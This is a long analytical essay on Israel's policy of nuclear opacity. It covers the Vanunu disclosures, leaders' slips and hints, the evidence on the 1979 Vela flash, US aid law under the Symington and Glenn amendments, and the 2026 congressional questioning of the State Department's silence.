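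An essay for E-International Relations, a website on world politics, describes Israel's policy of opacity as the result of several pressures rather than a calculated strategy. In 1962 a small meeting of Israel's top decision-makers chose to keep building the ability to make a bomb but to stop short of making one, because of American and international objections. When Israel did go further later in the decade, the United States accepted it on the condition that Israel stay silent. Eshkol had already seen in 1964 that doubt could be useful, but silence became the lasting policy because Israel needed to satisfy Washington.

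A state that does not acknowledge its nuclear weapons cannot easily tell its enemies what would make it use them. *The Roar of the Lone Lion* (2026), a report by Leonid Tsukanov for the Moscow think tank PIR Center, concludes that Israel would use its weapons only if its existence were in danger. Israel has published no nuclear doctrine, so Tsukanov had to rely on official statements and indirect evidence, as an Iranian or Egyptian planner would. The lack of a doctrine is less dangerous than it would be for a state that planned to use nuclear weapons early in a war, because an existential threshold is easy to guess.

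It is hard to show that the arsenal has prevented a war. Ben-Gurion wanted the bomb as insurance against a grand Arab coalition that could overwhelm the Israeli army, but Israel kept its conventional superiority throughout, so no such coalition ever gained the upper hand. Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973 despite the arsenal, and Israel won with conventional forces alone.

Israel Hayom credits fear of the bomb with reducing open attacks by neighbouring states, but Israel's stronger army and its 1979 peace treaty with Egypt would have produced the same trend. Supporters of the nuclear explanation sometimes add that the Arab armies of 1973 aimed only to retake land Israel had occupied in 1967, but those armies may have been unable to go further.

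Iran has since fired missiles at Israel, including at Dimona. Declaring the arsenal would probably not have prevented this. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 knowing that Britain had nuclear weapons. A nuclear threat that makes sense only when a country's survival is at stake does little to deter smaller attacks, whether or not the country has declared its weapons.

### Vanunu's photographs

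The most serious breach of the silence came from Mordechai Vanunu, a junior technician who started work at Dimona in the mid-1970s. He spent much of his time there in the underground separation plant that American visitors had never found. Before he lost his job in 1985, he smuggled in a camera and took about 60 photographs. In 1986 he brought the films to the *Sunday Times* in London, which had nuclear weapons experts examine the pictures and question him about his work.

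The photographs showed control rooms, production equipment and what appeared to be models of bomb parts. Vanunu also described how the plant worked and said it separated roughly 40 kilograms of plutonium a year. Producing that much would take a reactor power of about 130 megawatts, five times Dimona's design power, assuming a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day and 300 days of operation a year. Estimates of the reactor's true output now run from 70 to 150 megawatts, according to the Israeli site Babli. The newspaper concluded in its report of 5 October 1986 that Israel had between 100 and 200 nuclear weapons. Until then, most outsiders had estimated a couple of dozen. Vanunu described the production of tritium and lithium-6, materials used in boosted and thermonuclear weapons, which suggested that Israel had gone beyond the simple bombs of 1967.

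By the time the article appeared, Vanunu was a prisoner. An agent of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had befriended him in London under the name Cindy and persuaded him to fly with her to Rome. There Mossad agents drugged him on 30 September and took him to Israel by ship. The government admitted only in November that it was holding him. A court tried him in secret, convicted him of treason and espionage, and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He spent more than 11 of those years in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004, the state has restricted his travel and his contact with foreigners.

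In Arab News' *How long can Israel’s policy of deliberate nuclear ambiguity hold?*, the historian Ahron Bregman says that Israel's capture, jailing and continued restriction of Vanunu "just proves that it has probably got it". Vanunu's evidence was detailed and specialists found it plausible, so foreign analysts raised their estimates. But Israeli policy had never depended on keeping them ignorant, and the closed trial allowed the state to punish Vanunu for revealing secrets without telling the public which of his claims were true. Ministers could go on repeating the formula. Foreign governments could act on the photographs, but nothing obliged them to.

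The *Sunday Times* range is higher than today's estimate of about 90 warheads, even though Israel has had forty more years to produce plutonium, because the newspaper based its estimate only on plutonium production. Vanunu's testimony is much more direct evidence of how much plutonium Israel made than of how many bombs it assembled.

### Slips and hints

A later disclosure came from Prime Minister Ehud Olmert, in an interview with the German television channel N24 on 11 December 2006. He repeated the usual formula but departed from it when pressed about Iran. He said Iran "openly, explicitly and publicly threatens to wipe Israel off the map", then asked whether its pursuit of the bomb could be compared with the position of "America, France, Israel, Russia". Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control scholar, responded "Oops" in Arms Control Wonk's *Israel and Nuclear Opacity* (2006).

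Olmert's wording was slightly ambiguous. He had begun with "Without accepting your suggestion", according to The Irish Times' *Olmert creates storm in Israel on nuclear issue*, and the interviewer concluded that the prime minister had not confirmed the bomb. Officials then tried to add to the ambiguity. A spokesman told reporters that Olmert had been listing democracies, RFE/RL reported, while his office told others that he had been listing "responsible" nations. At a press conference with Chancellor Angela Merkel, covered in DW's *German-Israeli Talks*, Olmert restated the policy, saying that "it has not changed" and needed no further explanation.

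A list of democracies that includes Russia is not very convincing, but the explanations were only meant to put the formula back on record. Opposition politicians called the remark careless. The Independent reported suspicions that Olmert had meant it as a warning to Iran, though the scramble that followed makes a mistake look more likely. A week earlier Robert Gates, about to become US defense secretary, had also named Israel among the nuclear states, which annoyed Israeli officials.

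Benjamin Netanyahu made a plainer slip at a cabinet meeting in January 2020. Reading a prepared text about a gas pipeline deal with Greece and Cyprus, he called Israel a "nuclear power", then corrected himself to "energy power" with an embarrassed smile (The Algemeiner, *Netanyahu, in Apparent Stumble, Calls Israel ‘Nuclear Power’*, 2020), and nobody had to issue a clarification.

Deliberate hints are more careful. At the August 2018 ceremony renaming the Dimona complex after Peres, Netanyahu said, "Those who threaten to wipe us out put themselves in a similar danger," in a transcript that The Japan Times (2018) quotes. Ynetnews' *Israel signals no change on nuclear policy as U.S. reaffirms anti-proliferation drive* reports that in August 2022, as NPT members were opening their review conference in New York, Yair Lapid, then prime minister, spoke of defensive and offensive potential and of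 what the media call "other capabilities". Lapid was using the journalists' device in reverse, attributing to the media a phrase he wanted to use himself.

Amichai Eliyahu, the heritage minister, went much further in November 2023. He came from a far-right party and had no seat in the small group of ministers running the war in Gaza. When a radio interviewer asked him about a hypothetical nuclear strike on Gaza, he answered "That's one way", in TimesLIVE's (2023) translation. Netanyahu suspended him from cabinet meetings "until further notice" the same day. Eliyahu then said he had spoken metaphorically. Netanyahu said the comments were "not based in reality" and that the army would follow international law (Mecklin, 2023).

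Netanyahu's strong rebuke kept to the policy exactly, rejecting the idea of using a nuclear weapon without saying whether Israel had one. Eliyahu had done more damage than Olmert because he had talked about the weapon as an option in a current war against people living beside Israel. Such a threat also has nothing to do with the national survival that is supposed to justify the arsenal.

On 14 July 2026 Netanyahu told a conference in Dimona that he had just visited Moshe Edri, who runs both Israel's Atomic Energy Commission and the agency rebuilding the communities near Gaza. He said they had met nearby, "where they make textiles, at the textile factory". His audience knew this as a nickname for the reactor, taken from the 1960 cover story. In the same speech he warned Iran that its next attack would meet a much more powerful response.

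Journalists disagreed about how to interpret the remark. Ilana Curiel and Itamar Eichner of ynet took it at face value and reported that the prime minister had been to the reactor. Babli called it a slip of the tongue, while Kikar HaShabbat read it as a message to decision-makers in Tehran. NEWSru.co.il, a Russian-language Israeli site, pointed out that Netanyahu had never said "reactor" or "nuclear centre". He probably meant the joke, since it was an old one and he told it in Dimona within minutes of threatening Iran, and it contained nothing he needed to correct.

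About six weeks later, Netanyahu thanked staff at another Atomic Energy Commission site for work that secured Israel's future and survival, according to ABC Color's *Netanyahu reivindica la capacidad tecnológica de Israel durante visita a centro nuclear* (2026). His own office published the remarks, because they marked the launch of a physics programme for schoolchildren.

### What a weapon designer loses without a test

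Engineers can do much of the work on a bomb without a nuclear explosion. They can replace the plutonium core with another heavy metal, fire the conventional explosives around it, and use X-rays to see whether the metal compresses evenly. They can also test the electronics, the fuses and the missile. A simple fission bomb built this way will probably work. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design, and the first nuclear tests of the five recognised nuclear powers all succeeded. But success is not guaranteed, as North Korea's first test, in 2006, produced less than a kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT).

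Without a nuclear test, designers cannot reproduce the explosion itself, which matters most for weapons that are small, powerful or both. In a boosted weapon, fission heats a few grams of deuterium and tritium gas inside the core until the gas fuses and releases a burst of neutrons, which makes much more of the plutonium split. If the core falls a little short of the temperature needed, the gas does not ignite and most of the expected yield is lost. In a thermonuclear weapon, a fission explosion has to compress a separate fusion stage, so a weak first stage can cause the second to fail.

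Scientists trust computer models of nuclear explosions because they have compared the models with real explosions. Americans checked RADFLO, a program that models only the fireball, against many American and French air bursts before relying on it. A state that has never tested has no such results of its own. Several writers have reported that France shared test data with Israel, although neither government has confirmed this.

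Israel could therefore be fairly sure that its early fission bombs would work, but much less sure of anything more advanced. A fair chance of working may be enough for deterrence, because no enemy would attack in the hope that a bomb would fail. Even a single test would have been very valuable to designers who wanted to put boosted warheads on missiles, which is a motive for a secret test but not evidence that one took place.

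### The flash of 22 September 1979

The United States launched the Vela satellites between 1963 and 1970 to watch for nuclear explosions above ground, which the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had prohibited. Israel and South Africa had both joined the treaty. At 00:53 Universal Time on 22 September 1979, Vela 6911, about 110,000 kilometres up, recorded a double flash of light. Its view covered southern Africa, much of the South Atlantic, part of the Indian Ocean and part of Antarctica, all of it dark except for a little of Antarctica.

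The double flash is the signature of a nuclear explosion in the air. X-rays from the bomb heat the surrounding air to about a million degrees, creating a fireball that brightens as it grows. The fireball then cools, and the shock front at its edge hides the hotter gas inside, so the light fades. As the front expands further, it becomes transparent and the light from inside escapes, brightening the fireball again. The second flash lasts about 100 times longer than the first and carries 99 per cent of the energy. Lightning and other natural events can match either the brightness or the timing, but probably not both, according to Wright and De Geer's 2017 technical review, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*.

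Vela 6911 carried two light sensors called bhangmeters, one more sensitive than the other. Each measured brightness at intervals of less than a millisecond. Both recorded a dip at about 5 milliseconds and a second peak at about 53. These times depend on the size of the explosion, and they pointed to a yield of 1 to 2 kilotons, compared with about 15 at Hiroshima.

In October 1979 President Jimmy Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, appointed a panel of eight scientists under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They reported in May 1980 that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion", though they did not rule one out and could not calculate the odds.

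The panel's main objection concerned the two sensors. If both were recording the same distant light, each reading on one should always correspond to a particular reading on the other. That had held for 12 earlier explosions that Vela 6911 had recorded, but in September 1979 it held for the first flash and failed for the second. Two sensors about 30 centimetres apart record an explosion on Earth in the same way, but can record an object a few metres away quite differently. So the panel inferred that the light had come from close by. It suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked loose debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors. The Vela satellites had recorded about a hundred other unexplained signals, known as the "zoo", and the panel thought this was one more.

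The supporting evidence did not persuade the panel either. Two other Vela satellites had detected nothing, nor had two early-warning satellites with partly overlapping views. But clouds covered much of the region, and an explosion could have happened outside the satellites' field of view.

### The case against the panel

American intelligence agencies had already reached a different conclusion. A memo of 22 October 1979 for the National Security Council recorded their "high confidence" that a low-yield nuclear explosion had occurred. Several scientists who worked on nuclear detection also judged the signal nuclear. One American official, in a declassified document held by the National Security Archive, dismissed the panel's report as a whitewash "due to political considerations" and wrote that "the weight of the evidence points toward a nuclear event". The accusation was at least plausible,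 since a confirmed Israeli test would have triggered American laws on cutting off aid, but it does not show that the panel's physics was wrong.

The physical argument has turned out to be vulnerable, because stray light could have made the sensors disagree even about a real bomb. Once a bhangmeter triggered, it stopped correcting for background light, and stray light slowly crept into the recording as the satellite rotated. This normally showed only after about 60 to 100 milliseconds, and the panel cut off its 12 comparison curves where it began. But tests on Vela 6911 after the event found stray light after 10 to 20 milliseconds, and once after only 2. If that happened on 22 September, it would have distorted a second flash that peaked at 53 milliseconds.

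The panel's report also omitted a fault in the satellite's memory. From July 1972 to March 1978 the satellite lost the second half of every recording. Between then and the panel's report, only one confirmed explosion set off either sensor, and it was too faint for the less sensitive one. So the panel was comparing the 1979 signal with recordings at least seven years old, and the satellite had since outlived its design life. Wright and De Geer make a good case that the disagreement between the sensors does not exclude a bomb, but they cannot show that stray light caused the disagreement that night.

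They also consider a meteoroid impact unlikely. Vela 6911 had 26 sides, 24 of them covered in solar panels. Only an impact on one of the six panels next to the sensors could have thrown debris promptly into their view. Most debris from a brittle solar panel flies straight out from its surface, in this case away from the sensors. No one has published a model in which an impact produces two separate pulses with the right timing.

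One of their arguments is wrong. They multiply the share of zoo signals about as faint as this one (39 of 83) by the share that lasted more than a tenth of a second (3 of 83), get 0.017, and conclude that such a signal should turn up only once in about 5,000. But 0.017 is the chance for any one signal, or about one in 60, so a zoo of 83 should contain one or two. The shape of the signals is better evidence. No other zoo signal had a first flash like that of a confirmed nuclear test, and the two sensors' readings of zoo signals seldom matched.

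Underwater sound provides separate evidence. The US Naval Research Laboratory studied signals that reached Ascension Island directly and Newfoundland after a reflection, and traced them to shallow water between South Africa's Prince Edward and Marion Islands. The laboratory's full report has never become public. Researchers know it from letters and documents that describe it, so nobody outside government can check how well the signals match a nuclear blast. Ditsong Museums of South Africa also mentions an upper-atmosphere disturbance that the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico detected that day.

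The fallout evidence comes from sheep thyroids. In *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, a companion to the earlier article, De Geer and Wright (2018) analysed old American measurements of thyroids from sheep slaughtered in south-eastern Australia in October and November 1979. Some contained iodine-131, which nuclear fission produces and which collects in the thyroid. Half of it decays every eight days, so it could not have come from tests in earlier years. Rain fell on the area four days after the flash, and a weather study put the area downwind of the suspected site, as the NZ Herald reported. New Zealand sheep showed no iodine-131, but the plume would have passed south of them.

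The amounts were tiny, and De Geer and Wright claim only that they are consistent with a small test. Hospitals and nuclear reactors can release iodine-131 too. Still, the optical, acoustic and fallout evidence all points to about the same time and place, and a meteoroid would explain only the light. A nuclear explosion is the more likely explanation, but it has not been proven.

### Who could have done it

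Even if the flash was a bomb, the physical evidence does not identify its owner. Fission of either uranium or plutonium produces iodine-131, and no one has published an analysis of bomb debris. The argument that the bomb was Israel's therefore relies mostly on elimination. South Africa owned the nearest islands and was building its own bombs. But when President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that programme in 1993, he said South Africa had never tested one, and by its own later account it did not yet have enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb in September 1979. Israel had the material, the expertise, a reason to test and close military ties to South Africa.

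Carter wrote in his memoirs that American officials at the time also suspected a test by Israel and South Africa, according to Ynetnews' *Radioactive sheep said to prove Israel conducted illegal nuclear test*. Mecklin (2015) argues in *The Vela event of 1979* that the published information strongly supports an Israeli test with South African cooperation. *Israel*, a profile by NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, more cautiously lists a test that Israel is "believed to have conducted". No Israeli or South African document or participant has established that the test happened.

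If Israel did test, it broke the Partial Test Ban Treaty and probably the promise Meir gave Nixon. The test would have been as discreet as the arsenal, carried out on a cloudy night over an empty ocean, with an explosion small enough for the American government to doubt it had happened. The Ruina panel gave the government a respectable reason not to conclude that Israel had tested.

### The argument over ending opacity

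Some Israeli strategists want the government to reveal more. In June, the BESA Center (2026), an Israeli think tank, published a case for moving in small, prompt steps from "deliberate nuclear ambiguity" to "selective nuclear disclosure". The center argues that Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, and its allied armed groups threaten Israel with ballistic missiles and possibly with chemical or biological weapons. It says a more explicit nuclear threat would deter those attacks too, and that without one Israel must accept an endless war. The timing is related to a new law that requires each incoming government to write a national security strategy within 150 days.

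A related argument for publishing a doctrine is that enemies who know which acts would bring a nuclear response are less likely to cross the line by accident. Leaders under great stress also tend to fall back on procedures their staffs prepared earlier, so it helps to work out a doctrine in advance. E-International Relations reports both points and answers the first by noting that some uncertainty makes deterrence work better, and that leaders prefer not to commit to a particular response. The second is no reason to publish a doctrine, since a government can prepare one in secret.

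The BESA case is weak on credibility. Iran's leaders already know that Israel has nuclear weapons, and they fired missiles at it anyway. They presumably did not believe that Israel would answer a conventional barrage with a nuclear strike, and an official statement would not make that threat much more believable. Israel would have to persuade them that it would use nuclear weapons even when its survival was not at stake, which would be a much bigger change than admitting it has them and would also frighten its friends.

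Disclosure would do more harm abroad, where it would strain relations with the United States and Egypt and make Iran's complaint about a double standard more persuasive. In 2009 the Arab League decided that its members would leave the NPT if Israel declared its weapons, according to the Haaretz report that the essay cites. They might not have done so, since leaving would also have harmed them considerably. India and Pakistan offer better evidence that a declaration matters. Most governments knew or suspected that both had the bomb before they tested in 1998, yet the tests still changed how other states treated them and damaged the treaty. Yossi Melman, an Israeli journalist who has covered intelligence for decades, also called proposals to abandon the policy unwise in *Intelligence Report* (Melman 2013).

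Avner Cohen, who wrote the archival studies of Dimona with William Burr, calls opacity, or *amimut*, Israel's "original contribution to the nuclear age". His 2010 book *The Worst-Kept Secret* argues that it is incompatible with democracy, because citizens cannot judge a nuclear policy that their government will not admit to having, or ask who may order a launch or what the weapons cost. The Atomic Energy Commission operates without a law defining its powers, and a small group of Knesset members hears about the programme in secret. When Issam Makhoul, an Arab member, forced the first open Knesset debate on nuclear weapons in February 2000, it lasted less than an hour and several members walked out.

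In Cohen's account, censorship only partly explains the silence about the arsenal. Israelis have largely accepted that silence and regard nuclear questions as improper for public discussion, so journalists and politicians avoid them even where the law would let them speak. He wants Israel to acknowledge the arsenal in some careful form, arranged with Washington, and then govern it by law as other democracies do.

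Defenders of opacity can reply that all nuclear democracies keep targets, designs and launch procedures secret, and that a Knesset committee with full access could supervise the arsenal without any public admission. Such oversight would address the worry about reckless or incompetent officials, but voters would still have no way to reject the policy at an election.

Selective disclosure of the BESA kind would not help them either. It is aimed at Tehran, and the nuclear part of the new strategy document would probably stay at the highest level of classification. An Israeli government could release enough to strengthen a threat while telling its own citizens nothing about who controls the weapons. If Israel alone made the acknowledgement Cohen wants, it would break its 1969 promise, and American officials would have to respond publicly to a fact they have avoided mentioning for decades.

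## Washington's side of the bargain: no pressure and no acknowledgement

Under the 1969 understanding, American officials had to stop pressing Israel to disarm or join the NPT and avoid confirming what their own intelligence agencies had concluded. The United States, a powerful member of the nonproliferation regime (the treaty and the rules, institutions and habits that support it), became Israel's patron, shielding it from pressure. Within six years, a member of Congress had tested the arrangement.

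### What Congress could not find out in 1975

In 1974 the American intelligence agencies agreed, in a Top Secret estimate, that "Israel already has produced nuclear weapons". The next year a congressman asked the State Department what it knew about the Israeli programme. Two officials, Atherton and Kratzer, advised Joseph Sisco on the answer in a memorandum of 15 October 1975, now held by the National Security Archive. The CIA acknowledged believing that Israel had the weapons, but the department's officials wanted a far more equivocal reply. They wrote that a firm statement, if leaked, "would have the effect of fact" and do serious political damage in the Middle East and with American allies. So the department refused to tell Congress that it was certain.

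Kissinger was by then secretary of state, and the refusal matched his 1969 aim of preventing Israeli possession from becoming "an established international fact", a phrase The Washington Times (2009) quotes from his memo to Nixon.

In January 1978 the CIA released a summary of the 1974 estimate, apparently by mistake, and *The New York Times* reported its conclusion. No Arab government left the NPT over it, and American officials went back to saying nothing. The officials of 1975 had probably exaggerated the danger of a leak. But the episode is only weak evidence of what a formal statement would do, because a four-year-old paper that no president had endorsed did not have "the effect of fact" those officials feared.

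### Why officials may not repeat what is in the newspapers

Under the executive order on classified information that President Obama signed in 2009, a leak does not declassify a fact, and officials who confirm the leaked fact can lose their security clearance and their job. An official may be able to mention newspaper estimates that Israel has 90 warheads, but not confirm them.

The best-known rule about Israel is WNP-136, an Energy Department bulletin of September 2012. Even its title, "Guidance on Release of Information Relating to the Potential for an Israeli Nuclear Capability", does not acknowledge the arsenal. Grant Smith, a Washington researcher and critic of American policy on Israel, obtained a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, but the department had blacked out nearly all of it. Outsiders therefore don't know exactly what the guidance forbids.

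The case of James Doyle suggests how such rules can work. Doyle, a political scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, published an article in 2013 that argued for abolishing nuclear weapons. Reviewers at the laboratory had cleared it, but other officials then decided that it contained classified information. The laboratory dismissed him in July 2014, calling it a budget layoff. Officials never identified which passage they meant. Doyle's supporters suspected a sentence that listed Israel among the nuclear-armed countries whose enemies had attacked them anyway. If they were right, that sentence contributed to his dismissal, although any newspaper could have printed it.

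Senior officials mostly give stock answers. When a reporter asked Obama at his first press conference, in February 2009, whether any Middle Eastern country had nuclear weapons, he said he did not want to speculate. In CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel's nuclear weapons program* (2026), a State Department spokesman said the department does not comment on "specific platforms and postures".

Robert Gates departed from this practice at his Senate confirmation hearing in December 2006, when he listed "the Israelis to the west" among the nuclear powers surrounding Iran. Gates was still a nominee, and the government he was about to join did not adopt his words, so a group of House Democrats overstated the case when they later called this a direct acknowledgement by a senior official. The lawmakers also cited 2015 testimony by Anthony Cordesman and Eric Edelman, neither of whom held government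 office at the time.

### Letters from the president

The Washington Times noted that no single document describes the 1969 accord. This was a weakness for Israel, because a new president could be unaware of the accord or not feel bound by it. Israeli governments have reportedly dealt with this by asking each president for a letter.

Most of what outsiders know about the letters comes from Adam Entous's 2018 report in *The New Yorker*, which relied largely on unnamed officials. According to Entous, Bill Clinton signed the first in connection with the 1998 Wye River talks between Israel and the Palestinians, assuring Israel that American arms control initiatives would not weaken its deterrent. George W. Bush signed a similar letter, as did Obama in 2009 and Donald Trump in 2017. At some point, Israeli officials added a statement that Israel would defend itself by itself, so that no later president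 could offer American nuclear protection in place of Israel's own weapons. *Axios* reported in 2021 that Joe Biden had reaffirmed the understandings to Prime Minister Naftali Bennett.

Nobody has published the letters. Former officials told Entous that they refer to the arsenal only indirectly. Israeli leaders took them as a promise that Washington would not press Israel to give up its nuclear weapons while it faced threats to its existence. The wording leaves room for a narrower interpretation, much as the word "introduce" did in 1968.

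A letter of this kind is not a treaty, and a president could decline to sign it. Its main effect is to make a new president choose early, at Israel's request, between following his predecessors and starting a quarrel. Trump's aides found no copies of the earlier letters when they moved into the White House, because the outgoing administration's papers had gone to the archives, but the Israelis had kept their copies.

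### What the Symington and Glenn amendments forbid

American law gives presidents another reason to avoid the subject. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, Congress passed two amendments, named after Senators Stuart Symington and John Glenn, that restrict aid to countries trading in technology for making bomb material. They cover enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, and reprocessing. Both amendments are now part of the Arms Export Control Act.

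| Provision | Trigger | What stops | How a president can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symington (1976) | Importing or exporting enrichment equipment, material or technology since 4 August 1977, without safeguards on all the recipient's nuclear facilities | Economic and military aid, military credits | Certify that a cut-off would seriously harm vital US interests, and that the country has given reliable assurances that it will not acquire nuclear weapons |
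| Glenn, on reprocessing (1977) | Importing or exporting reprocessing equipment, material or technology since 4 August 1977 | Economic and military aid, military credits | Certify that a cut-off would seriously damage non-proliferation aims or endanger US security |
| Glenn, on explosions (1977, widened 1994) | Exploding or receiving a nuclear device, for a state that the NPT does not count as a nuclear-weapon state | Most aid, arms sales, government credits, many exports | Delay for 30 days of congressional session; waive only after Congress votes to allow it |

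Having nuclear weapons does not alone trigger any of these provisions. Israel's main known foreign purchase, the French separation plant, was finished in 1965, twelve years before the cut-off date. The uranium missing from the Pennsylvania plant also disappeared in the 1960s. Between 1979 and 1983 an American businessman, Richard Smyth, shipped about 800 krytrons, fast switches that can fire a bomb's detonators, to Israel without the required licences. Congress added a provision on smuggling bomb-related goods out of the United States, but it covers only exports since August 1985.

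The Glenn Amendment, which covers nuclear explosions, counts Israel as a state without nuclear weapons, however many it has, because it uses the NPT's 1967 cut-off. A finding that Israel was behind the 1979 flash would therefore have triggered the amendment at the time. The version in force since 1994 applies only to later explosions.

### Whether acknowledgement would end American aid

Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how far the amendments reach. Archbishop Desmond Tutu, the South African anti-apartheid leader, interpreted them most broadly, writing in a 2020 article that they ban aid to "nuclear proliferators and countries that acquire nuclear weapons". Sam Husseini quotes the article in *Rubio Refuses to Address Threat of Israel's Nuclear Weapons*. The amendments are narrower than Tutu's description, because only particular transfers and explosions trigger the ban.

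Grant Smith makes the more careful argument that the government already knows enough about Israel's programme to apply the amendments, and that presidents use secrecy to avoid doing so. He sued in 2016 to stop the aid. A federal judge dismissed the case because Smith lacked standing, meaning he had not shown a personal injury the court could remedy. The court did not decide whether he was right about the amendments.

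On the narrowest reading, aid continues until a president formally determines that a trigger has occurred, and the amendments set no deadline for deciding. No president has made such a determination about Israel. But a president can act without an admission from the country concerned. In 1979 Jimmy Carter cut off aid to Pakistan over imported enrichment technology while its government denied that it wanted a bomb.

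The narrow reading fits the text best. An official statement that Israel has nuclear weapons would not cut off aid by itself, but it would make the president's position harder. Members of Congress would ask where Israel had obtained its equipment, and evidence of one unsafeguarded import of enrichment or reprocessing technology after August 1977 could support a determination. The Symington waiver would also become almost unusable, because the president must certify that he has reliable assurances that the country will not acquire nuclear weapons, and he could hardly do so after confirming that it already had them. Without such a statement, he could at least cite Rabin's 1969 assurance that Israel would not become a nuclear-weapon state.

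CNN's wording, that transparency "might" bring sanctions or arms embargoes, is about right. Congress could also change the law. In their May 2026 letter to the secretary of state, the House Democrats offered to legislate if disclosure caused legal trouble, citing the Hyde Act of 2006, which opened civil nuclear trade with India. The response to India's and Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests is a closer precedent. Clinton imposed the Glenn sanctions, Congress soon gave the president power to waive them, and Bush lifted those that remained in September 2001, when he wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Congress could make a similar exception for Israel, but it would have to vote in public on a subject that the American and Israeli governments have kept out of public debate.

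CNN reported in early November 2026 that Trump had said the United States might end its nearly $4 billion a year in military aid to Israel because Israelis "no longer need it". The Symington Amendment would then have little aid left to cut off, since it does not cover weapons that Israel buys with its own money.

### The challenge of 2026

Before the United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026, members of Congress had rarely questioned the silence. At a hearing on 25 March, Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, what nuclear capability Israel had. DiNanno said he could not answer.

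On 4 May Castro and 29 other House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Rostampour (2026), in *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons*, called the letter a rare congressional effort to challenge the policy. The signatories included Don Beyer and John Garamendi, who lead the congressional working group on nuclear weapons and arms control. No Republican signed.

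The lawmakers asked Rubio eleven questions and requested answers by 18 May, according to the text Joaquin Castro's office (2026) published. They asked what warheads and launchers Israel has, whether it produces plutonium at Dimona, and whether it can enrich uranium. The enrichment question also matters legally because an answer might reveal imports covered by the Symington Amendment. The lawmakers also asked whether Israel had told American officials what would lead it to use nuclear weapons, and whether it had promised not to use them against Iran. Because Iranian missiles had been aimed at Dimona, the lawmakers asked what a strike on the site could do to Americans in the region. The last three questions concerned the official silence, including who had ordered it and which officials had to obey.

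The State Department's reply answered none of Castro's questions about Israel's nuclear capabilities. *Castro Demands Answers from Secretary Rubio on Israel's Nuclear Capabilities* quotes the reply's central sentence: "We refer you to the Government of Israel for your questions about Israel's capabilities." Castro called the response bizarre. Israel's government has a policy of not answering such questions, so the referral produced no answer.

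At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 3 June, Castro asked Rubio directly whether Israel has nuclear weapons. "I think most of the world assesses that they do," Rubio replied. He added that the weapons had never been publicly acknowledged, which he called a feature of American foreign policy. Aydogan (2026), in *Rubio dodges Israel nuclear question, pushes for 'classified' setting*, reported that he spoke of a delicate balance "between different equities", meaning competing interests, and offered a fuller answer in a closed session.

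CNN called this perhaps the frankest public assessment by any American diplomat. It was frank mainly about the policy of silence. On the weapons, Rubio attributed the conclusion to others, as Israeli journalists do when they cite "foreign reports". Castro told him that Congress did not know Israel's red lines for using nuclear weapons. The Grenada Chronicle reported that Castro was shocked that the government would not try to find out and inform the committee that oversees it. Rubio called the question fair.

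Nothing published since then shows that Castro received the fuller answer. The National reported that the policy had not changed by late November. That month Castro told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that the administration still refused to give even the most basic information about Israel, though it readily briefed Congress on North Korea, China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Iran. Yakın Doğu Haber's *ABD'de bir ilk* (2026), a Turkish summary of the interview, also reports that he plans to use the majority's powers in the next Congress. A House majority can call hearings, subpoena documents and attach conditions to spending bills. It could demand the department's written guidance on staying silent about the arsenal, a more modest demand than one for the number of warheads.

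### The case for silence

Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, gave CNN the usual defence of the policy. He argued that Israel declaring itself a nuclear power "may increase pressures on other countries in the region to follow suit", and that the United States would not want an arms race there.

Kroenig's argument does not depend on those countries being unaware of Israel's weapons, so the objection that they already know does not refute it. A government can know of a rival's weapon for decades and face little pressure at home to match it, as long as nobody makes it respond. An official announcement could bring demonstrations, parliamentary debates and taunts from rivals. Even Joe Cirincione, who wants to end the policy, concedes in *Time to Stop Pretending Israel Does Not Have Nuclear Weapons* that it may at first have relieved public pressure on Arab states.

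It is hard to tell how much silence still helps keep Israel's neighbours from seeking nuclear weapons. They may have refrained because they lacked the means, relied on American protection, or believed that Israel would use its weapons only to survive. In 2023 the Saudi crown prince said his country would have to get the bomb if Iran did. This could mean that Saudi leaders do not mind Israel's weapons much, in which case acknowledgement would change little, or that opacity has made the weapons easier to ignore. Kroenig was talking about an Israeli announcement, while Castro wants American officials to speak. Arab governments might treat the two alike, but an American statement would not come with an Israeli doctrine or a threat.

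One of Kissinger's original reasons for silence, the fear that the Soviet Union would give the Arab states a nuclear guarantee, disappeared when the Soviet Union collapsed. Washington's silence evidently did not stop Saudi Arabia from signing a mutual defence agreement with nuclear-armed Pakistan in September 2025, though it is uncertain whether that agreement includes nuclear protection.

A reader who replied to Cirincione's essay raised a more practical objection. Spokesmen disown remarks by Israeli politicians that appear to admit the weapons exist, and the reader argued that this habit restrains far-right ministers who might otherwise make open nuclear threats. Netanyahu's suspension of Amichai Eliyahu in 2023 gives this some support, but the restraint is patchy. A month before Eliyahu spoke, Tally Gotliv, a Knesset member from Netanyahu's party, publicly urged the use of the Jericho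 missile and called it a "Doomsday weapon". Under an open policy, a prime minister could still punish reckless threats, as leaders of declared nuclear states can, but he would lose the convenient excuse that the minister had broken a national rule.

### The case against silence

Castro and his colleagues argue that the United States cannot have a coherent non-proliferation policy in the Middle East while it refuses to discuss Israel's nuclear weapons. Their example is Saudi Arabia, which wants American nuclear technology without giving up the right to enrich uranium. The cooperation agreement was before Congress in late 2026. Members have to judge what the Saudis might do with enrichment, but the officials who negotiated the agreement will not publicly discuss the only nuclear arsenal in the region.

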